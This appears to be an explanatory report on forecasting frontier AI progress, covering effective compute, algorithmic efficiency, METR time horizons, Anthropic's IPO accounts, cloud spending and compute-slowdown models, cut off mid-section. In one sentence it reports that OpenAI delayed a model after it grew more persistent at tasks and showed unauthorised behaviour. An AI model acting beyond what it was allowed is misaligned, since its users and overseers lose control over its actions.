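# Forecasting how commercial incentives and security regulation constrain frontier AI progress

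## What is being forecast and what can slow it

In June 2026, OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6 Sol but could supply it only to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI still had to fund its next model with income from GPT-5.6 Sol and money from investors who expected such income.

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually extend past trends in computing power, software and spending, but those trends come mostly from years when companies could sell finished models largely as they liked. In 2026, governments and the companies themselves began to hold models back for security reasons. Forecasters now also have to estimate how much these restrictions delay a given ability, and for whom, which depends on what is restricted.

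### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to such a model: data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a trained model) and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people combine them. The central stage is *pretraining*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his account, most other techniques only harness the intelligence that results. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

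Two companies can use the same training compute, yet one can end up with a more capable model because it has better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines *algorithmic efficiency* by how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, with less compute meaning higher efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

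*Effective compute* puts the two together. Let C be training compute and A the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Then

effective compute = C × A

and, since logarithms turn a product into a sum,

growth in effective compute = growth in C + growth in A,

where each growth rate is the logarithm of the factor by which the quantity multiplies in a year.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Together, these rates make effective compute grow twelvefold a year, so a hundredfold gain takes about 22 months. If a restriction cut the growth of training compute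 to twofold a year without affecting algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and the hundredfold gain would take about 31 months, nine months longer.

That figure is much less certain than it looks, first because nobody knows A well. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the unrestricted hundredfold gain would take ten months instead of 22, so the disagreement about algorithms moves the date by more than the restriction does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds rates from twofold to four-hundredfold, with a median near tenfold, and calls its own method quite unreliable. Estimates vary partly because they depend on the baseline. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the same sequence of models shows efficiency gains of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, an older kind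 of neural network, and hardly any when compared with a standard version of the transformer, the design that replaced them. Prices don't resolve the uncertainty either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that fall also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge.

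The other weakness is that the two terms are not independent. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that find and test better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Some improvements are also useful only in very large models, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress too. If the restriction in the example also cut the growth of A from threefold to twofold, the delay would double from nine months to about eighteen. The identity holds by definition and does not describe how restricting one term affects the other.

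Effective compute is also different from ability. A common measure of ability, tracked by the AI testing organisation METR, is the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 and 2025, it doubles about every three and a half months, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts to roughly tenfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that a function F relates effective compute to time horizon, so that time horizon = F(C × A). The shape of F is inferred from past data, and forecasters have to assume that it will stay the same.

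These rates may not last. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which fall by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The models all come from one company and were measured on text from its own codebase, so the size of the jump may differ elsewhere. A commentator from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks that gains in efficiency, more than compute, make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, A now accounts for more of the sum, and a rule that caps only C limits less of it than before.

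### From money to capability and back

AI companies spend revenue and investment on chips and researchers, which they use to build more capable models. Those models bring in revenue, and the prospect of more revenue attracts investment. Spending has to grow quickly to sustain the trends above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computing hardware provides per dollar grows only about 1.3 times each year. At that rate, fourfold annual growth in training compute requires roughly threefold annual growth in spending, unless training runs get longer or use a larger share of a company's chips.

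A company can also shortcut the loop by using its own model to help build the next one, which requires no customers. This is the most important kind of *internal deployment*.

A security rule, whether a government imposes it or a company adopts it, can apply at four points in this loop: chip supply, training, internal deployment and release.

**Chip supply.** A rule on chip supply reduces C directly. Governments like such rules because chips are physical. Sastry and colleagues argue that an authority can detect large clusters of chips, count them and keep people away from them much more easily than it could with data or algorithms. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences, with the aim of restricting Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs,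 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents much of its computing abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely.

Rules on training govern the use of chips that already exist. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks that does not affect the models it already sells. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. But the resulting capabilities could be delayed by more or less than six weeks. Research on algorithms can continue during the wait, so the later run may begin with better ones and make up part of the lost time.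 However, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work, which slows that research.

**Internal deployment.** A rule on internal deployment affects the short cut, and so mainly A. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Such a wait goes unnoticed by customers and loses no sales, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that would let regulators block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

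**Release.** A company may delay a model or limit it to *restricted access*, which means supplying it only to approved customers. This reduces revenue first and the company's supply of chips later, if at all, because investors consider expected sales and not only recent ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. A rule that covers only release also lets the company keep using the model internally. Release restrictions are the ones the public notices most, but for some time they may slow frontier progress the least.

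### Internal date, public date and direction

People who ask when a certain kind of AI will arrive may have any of three things in mind. The *internal date* is the day the capability first exists inside some company. The *public date* is the day ordinary customers can use it. *Direction* is the kind of system companies choose to build, such as a general agent that works unsupervised or a narrower product for one profession.

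Forecasters now need to distinguish the date a company develops a capability from the date it releases it, because the two are no longer reliably close. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale. One of its examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly and keep them for internal use. If they did, the trend line through released models would flatten even though capabilities arrived no later inside the companies, and a forecaster who relied on public tests would report a slowdown that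 had not happened.

Commercial incentives bear on each of the three, and they do not all push the same way.

Money brings the internal date forward by buying chips. It can also push the date back, because chips used to serve customers are not available to train the next model, and a company known for caution could damage its reputation by rushing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further. He writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that responsible practices spread because recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer companies that have them. He is describing his own company, which benefits from this argument. Still, if customers and staff reward caution, competition can slow development as well as speed it up.

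Companies have a commercial reason to release a model to the public quickly, since a model that nobody can buy earns nothing. They also have a commercial reason to delay a model that misbehaves, because business customers would object to it. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Release also exposes a model to *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. A company that fears copying has a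 commercial reason to restrict access, apart from any danger to the public.

Customer demand and shortages influence what kinds of models AI companies build. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for complex professional projects that produces better slides and spreadsheets. The Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the meantime, it has released a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that it says matches models three or four times as large. Z.AI kept building despite scarcity, though scarcity may have changed what it built. Some of Mills's sources think American companies could adapt too, by keeping their strongest models internal and selling products for particular fields such as science or mathematics. This would delay the public release of a general system, perhaps permanently, without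 changing when the companies have one internally, and would still bring in revenue for the next round of chips.

### Forecasts that depend on an assumption

A *conditional forecast* holds only if a stated assumption is true, and most forecasts of AI progress are conditional. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) considered it plausible that progress until 2030 would slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Their summary gives shortages of data and energy as examples of what might slow it, but not a decision to slow down. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, and it stops being accurate once AI systems can drive algorithmic progress by their own labour.

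The most important condition on these forecasts is that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a capability a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2029 without a deliberate slowdown and a 30% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 50% likely. The overall chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%. Quoting the 60% as an unconditional forecast would overstate the forecaster's confidence. The 45% already accounts for a possible slowdown, so lowering it further for that reason would count the slowdown twice.

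A subtler mistake is to overlook that the pace of progress affects whether a slowdown happens. Companies and governments are more likely to slow down when progress is fast and alarming, so the futures without a slowdown include a large share in which progress disappointed. The chance of a capability by 2029 *given that* no slowdown happens may therefore be well below the chance if something *prevented* companies from slowing down. To measure the delay that a restriction causes, a forecaster needs the second probability, which describes the same world with the same fast progress but without the restriction.

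## How revenue and capital pay for computing power

The delay a rule causes depends on how fast companies would have bought computing power without it. That pace became easier to estimate when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, because it had to publish a prospectus with its accounts and supplier contracts.

### From expected sales to chips

AI companies order most of their computing power before they have the income to pay for it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic estimates what it will need and signs a contract with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which prepares a data centre, installs the chips and charges Anthropic as the capacity becomes available. The number of chips that began working in late 2026 therefore reflects the revenue that Anthropic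 and its investors expected in 2025.

Anthropic can pay for computing power from revenue, share sales or borrowing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. In its initial public offering, it sold shares at $83 each. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). About $79.4 billion of the public sale goes to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so investors would probably have supplied more money.

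Anthropic has borrowed little so far. It owed $6.2 billion at the end of September. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so borrowing is more expensive for it than for the large cloud companies, which do most of the borrowing and building in its place.

### Anthropic's revenue and obligations

Anthropic's *run rate*, its current revenue scaled up to a year, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* takes both figures from the amended prospectus. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), so one strong month can raise the run rate a lot. Anthropic booked $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months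 of 2026.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its run rate rose 14% in October, which would compound to 48% over three months, so October roughly continued the third quarter's pace.

The obligations are much larger than the revenue. On 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and extending to 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. A confidential draft seen by Reuters in September gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reported the same figure. The two totals count different things, so part of the increase may not be new spending.

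The $900.9 billion is a total of contract commitments, some of them conditional, not a debt or a forecast of what Anthropic will spend. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of it to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) finds another $213.8 billion in agreements that one side can end or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier obtains financing and permits. The total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

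Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, according to an analysis by the brokerage Ashika, summarised in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). Dividing revenue by these ratios gives a quarterly compute bill that rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Part of the increase came from $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that its loss was mainly due to this short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic pays a premium later if it orders too little compute in advance, but pays for idle machines if it orders too much.

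Ashika estimates that Anthropic breaks even at $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue per dollar of committed compute. At the higher ratio, the $70.7 billion due in the first year requires about $88 billion of revenue, slightly more than the October run rate. If the total through 2030 includes that first year, the remaining $381 billion is due between October 2027 and the end of 2030. That averages about $117 billion a year, which requires about $147 billion of annual revenue, nearly twice the October rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts the required revenue higher, at hundreds of billions a year, and warns that Anthropic could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

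A capability forecast also depends on how much of the compute goes into new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% used to serve paying customers and at least $5.93 billion going to training, research and internal use. By this estimate, customers pay for far more compute than they use.

### The cloud companies' spending

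Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

Google, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for all of this from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had a surplus. The other three have turned to outside capital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech,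 utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors have begun to object to spending on computing power. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost about 12% of its market value in one day after publishing its results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. A fall in the share price does not stop construction, but it means the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

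### How much outside money growth requires

A simple calculation shows when investors begin to determine the pace. Let S be everything a company spends in a year, mostly on compute, and R its revenue. The amount G that it must raise outside is

G = S − R.

In the invented example below, in billions of dollars, spending triples each year. That is roughly what fourfold annual growth in training compute requires.

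| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned spending | 80 | 240 | 720 |
| Revenue, if it doubles each year | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| To be raised outside | 0 | 80 | 400 |
| To be raised outside if revenue grows 2.5-fold | 0 | 40 | 220 |
| To be raised outside if revenue triples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible spending if revenue doubles and investors withdraw | 80 | 160 | 320 |

In the first year, customers pay for all the computing power. If revenue doubles each year, investors have to supply more than half of the money by the third year. If revenue instead grows 2.5-fold each year, the amount investors have to supply in the third year falls by almost half. A small error in the revenue forecast therefore causes a large error in the estimate of how much the company depends on investors.

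If investors withdraw after the first year, spending can grow only as fast as revenue. It reaches 320 in the third year instead of 720, and gets to 720 about fourteen months late. Because each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing every year, the compute the company can buy still grows 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold. This may be optimistic, because it assumes that revenue keeps doubling even though the company has less compute to serve customers and improve its models.

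Anthropic itself is further from this danger than its obligations suggest. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the flotation and private sale added about $105 billion, for a total of about $237 billion. Suppose its revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year. At Ashika's ratio of 1.25, about $65 billion of this could pay for compute each year. Fixed obligations through the end of 2030 would exceed that income by about $176 billion, which the company could cover from its reserves. Contracts without a fixed price could use up most or all of the remaining reserves, and large payments would still be due after 2030. But if investors withdrew, Anthropic would have to stop signing new contracts long before it failed to pay for existing ones. Forecasters should then expect compute to grow more slowly from about 2028, with little effect on the capacity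 already on order.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Much of the outside money comes from companies that sell chips or computing power. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the $26 billion of private shares. Anthropic may also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom by issuing notes to it. Critics call such arrangements circular because the AI company spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's products, and the supplier then reports sales that it has in effect paid for itself. If the critics are right, the trend in AI revenue that forecasters extend partly reflects a trend in lending.

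The accounts only weakly support this charge as it applies to Anthropic's own revenue. That revenue comes from people and businesses that use Claude, and doesn't include money that suppliers invest. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Investors' money has also hardly flowed back to suppliers yet. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June and still held about $131 billion of it. Customers had therefore paid for most of the compute that Anthropic had used. The private shares and the Broadcom notes together also come to only $68 billion, or about 7.5% of the contract obligations.

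Anthropic could still lose some of this revenue if, for security reasons, it blocks customers who break its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that such customers, probably including AI companies engaged in distillation, provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue.

The criticism applies better to the suppliers. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic. SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion under its agreements with Anthropic, but either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in early 2027. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion, equal to about a fifth of the $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business reports. Investors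 who treat such orders as proof of broad demand may be counting one company's expectations several times.

This matters to a forecaster even if every sale is genuine, because it makes the sources of money depend on one another. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, suppliers' sales and the value of their investments would fall together, leaving them less to invest just when AI companies needed more. Radar Digital notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. Anthropic could therefore have enough cash to pay for the capacity and still not receive it. In the example above, it would be a mistake to treat R and investors' willingness to cover G as independent.

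### Whether larger projects slow the growth of compute

The research group Epoch AI, using figures up to mid-2025, argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because of the time each expansion takes, rather than a lack of money. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn, so they would pay for one expansion and wait until the resulting product reached customers before deciding on the next, instead of multiplying their spending a thousandfold at once. Epoch AI calls the time from planning a model to deploying it the *lead time*, and estimates that it grows with the size of the investment.

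| Investment in compute | Main thing the company must obtain | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
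| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It put OpenAI's stock of compute at more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because each expansion has to wait for the last, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. Suppose each expansion multiplies compute by 2.2 and would take a year if lead times didn't grow. A factor of 2.2 is about 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so with lead times growing by a year per tenfold increase, each expansion takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. The first five take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03, 2.37 and 2.71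 years, or about ten years in total instead of five, and bring the stock to roughly $770 billion.

The result depends heavily on how much lead time each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI concedes that the addition might be "4 months instead of 8 months", though neither figure matches its headline estimate of a year. The same calculation gives a delay of about three and a half years if each increase adds eight months, and less than two years if it adds four.

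Spending since then shows no such slowdown. Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of the first half of 2025, compared with the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI took as its starting point for OpenAI. The four largest cloud companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, judging from Fitzgerald's comparison, and will spend about $730 billion in 2026, which is growth of 1.7-fold a year. Their spending grew slightly faster than that in the latest quarter. Investors also did not wait for each project to succeed before funding the next. Revenue from existing models rose so quickly that companies signed contracts for the next data centres before the last ones had opened.

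The evidence on lead times is more favourable to Epoch AI. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity from outside providers arrived late, and Anthropic paid its premium for short-term compute because it needed capacity sooner than its long-term contracts could deliver. Long lead times have so far raised prices and postponed deliveries more than they have reduced spending. Some sites are built quickly, such as Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that its owner finished in 122 days. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the full capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expects the last of its enlarged order from SpaceX by December. Anthropic could move so fast partly because someone else had already built the first site, and it can repeat this only while others have capacity to spare.

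It is also too early to call the forecast wrong. Companies ordered much of the compute they used in 2026 at least a year earlier, and Epoch AI expected that they could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training. A clearer test will come in 2027 and 2028. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. If that figure covers only the four largest, it would be about 1.6 times their 2026 total, which is somewhat slower growth than this year's. If it covers more companies, growth would be slower still.

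### An earlier prediction of a compute slowdown

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar prediction some years earlier that can now be checked. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a well-known model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET thought a slowdown might already have begun and was almost certain that growth could not continue at the old rate, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large training runs congested the connections between processors.

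Growth since then has been about as fast or a little slower. *From AGI to ASI* puts it at fourfold a year over the last decade, and Epoch AI uses fivefold. CSET may therefore have been right that the exact rate would not last. But it also advised policymakers to prepare for a turn away from "more compute" as the main strategy, and the companies have since scaled up their compute many times over.

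CSET mistakenly treated the cost of training as an obstacle without allowing for what the models might earn. A training run that looks impossibly expensive to a company with few customers may be affordable to one with an $81 billion run rate. Forecasters can easily make the same error with any limit they measure against present budgets. The error affects Epoch AI's argument less, since higher revenue does not make a power plant quick to build. CSET had stronger grounds for expecting better hardware and algorithms to supply part of the progress.

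### Power and memory chips

Electricity is hard to obtain quickly at any price. The first Colossus site needs about 300 megawatts, and a data centre ten times as large would need several gigawatts. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle alone plans to add 7 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, and that one gigawatt is about what 750,000 American homes use. Epoch AI found that the largest power plants in the United States took two to six years to build. A new site also needs a connection to the grid. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres require, but this does not shorten the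 work. Local opposition is another obstacle. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes that American voters overwhelmingly backed moratoria on data-centre construction in the November midterm elections.

The supply of memory chips is another limit. An AI processor without fast memory beside it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a memory shortage leaves companies with processors they cannot use. Manufacturers can increase output by upgrading a factory or building a new one. Epoch AI estimates that an upgrade takes about two years and a new factory four to five. These estimates refer mainly to processors, but memory factories also need specialised buildings and equipment, so a similar delay is a reasonable first guess.

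When the supply of computing power grows more slowly than spending, prices rise. If companies triple their spending while suppliers can only double their output, each unit of computing costs 50% more. A forecaster who converts spending into compute at last year's prices will then overestimate how much companies can buy. During a chip shortage, a rule that makes one company buy fewer chips may reduce total compute very little, because other companies still waiting for chips will probably buy them instead.

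## How slower growth in computing power delays capabilities

If money, electricity or chips run short later this decade, companies will add computing power more slowly and their models will reach a given ability later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in November 2025, gives the simplest estimate of the delay. They conclude that if growth in computing power halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too. This depends on the disputed assumption that AI systems will not improve AI software fast enough to make up for the shortfall in computing power.

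### Why the time horizon would follow compute

The model starts from the function F that turns effective compute into a time horizon:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon in minutes at a 50% success rate, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. A separate equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is *experimental compute*, the computing power researchers use to test new ideas. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β measures how much harder further gains become once researchers have found the easy ones. The equation comes from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. That model usually counts researchers as the input, but here the only input is compute.

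Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. More experiments speed up research, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. The two effects balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

The ratio λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI, according to an estimate the paper cites, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If compute growth changes, algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new pace within months. The paper therefore ignores this transition.

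Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. The multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) must then have been constant as well, which means that every doubling of effective compute lengthened the time horizon by the same factor. If this stays true,

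future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth. The paper estimates γ at 0.454, so the multiplier is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. This is reasonably close to OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. If the growth of compute halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The type of compute a rule restricts matters more. If a rule halved the growth of training compute but did not restrict compute for experiments, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter, according to the formula.

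### A test on two families of models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether γ is constant by comparing models that differ in training compute but very little in their algorithms. They used two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

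A single slope relating time horizon to compute explains 91% of the variation within the groups compared, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The Llama models' time horizons come from running them on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and the others are inferred from benchmark scores. The line flattens somewhat among the largest models. Meta trained Llama models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Correcting for this raises the share explained to 95%.

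The test covers only two model families, and the authors do not consider it decisive. It also cannot test the part of the theory in which more compute produces better algorithms, because all models in a family share the same algorithms. That effect accounts for nearly half of the multiplier.

Any remaining flattening in the returns to compute would lengthen the delay. In a version of the forecast where each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, a slowdown delays the one-week time horizon by seven years, compared with two in the straight-line version. If returns rise instead, the straight-line version overstates the delay.

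### The projected delays

To turn the formula into dates, the authors reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute since 2018 from tax filings and outside estimates. They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

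| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One week at 50% | About 2 years |
| One month at 50% | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month at 80% | About 7 years |

More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins. AI systems can complete longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so in 2028 they will be further from completing month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Some work is worth handing to an AI system only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time, and the forecasting model implies an even longer delay in reaching that level.

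The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Let n be the number of doublings still needed, d the current doubling time, and k the new growth of compute as a fraction of the old. Then

delay = n × d × (1/k − 1).

Suppose the best model can do 16-hour tasks and a forecaster wants to know when a model will be able to do tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, reaching 167 hours takes about 13.5 months. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes eight months and the same progress takes 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months. If compute growth falls by a quarter, the delay is 4.5 months.

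A slowdown that starts later causes a shorter delay. If compute growth halves nine months from now, only 4.5 months of the original timeline will remain, and they will take twice as long, so the delay will be 4.5 months. The assumed trend matters just as much. With the seven-month doubling time in the data behind the paper, halving compute growth immediately would cause a delay of almost two years.

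### Models in which more than compute improves algorithms

Forecasters who expect smaller delays mostly accept the general form of the equation for algorithms:

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × (research input)^λ

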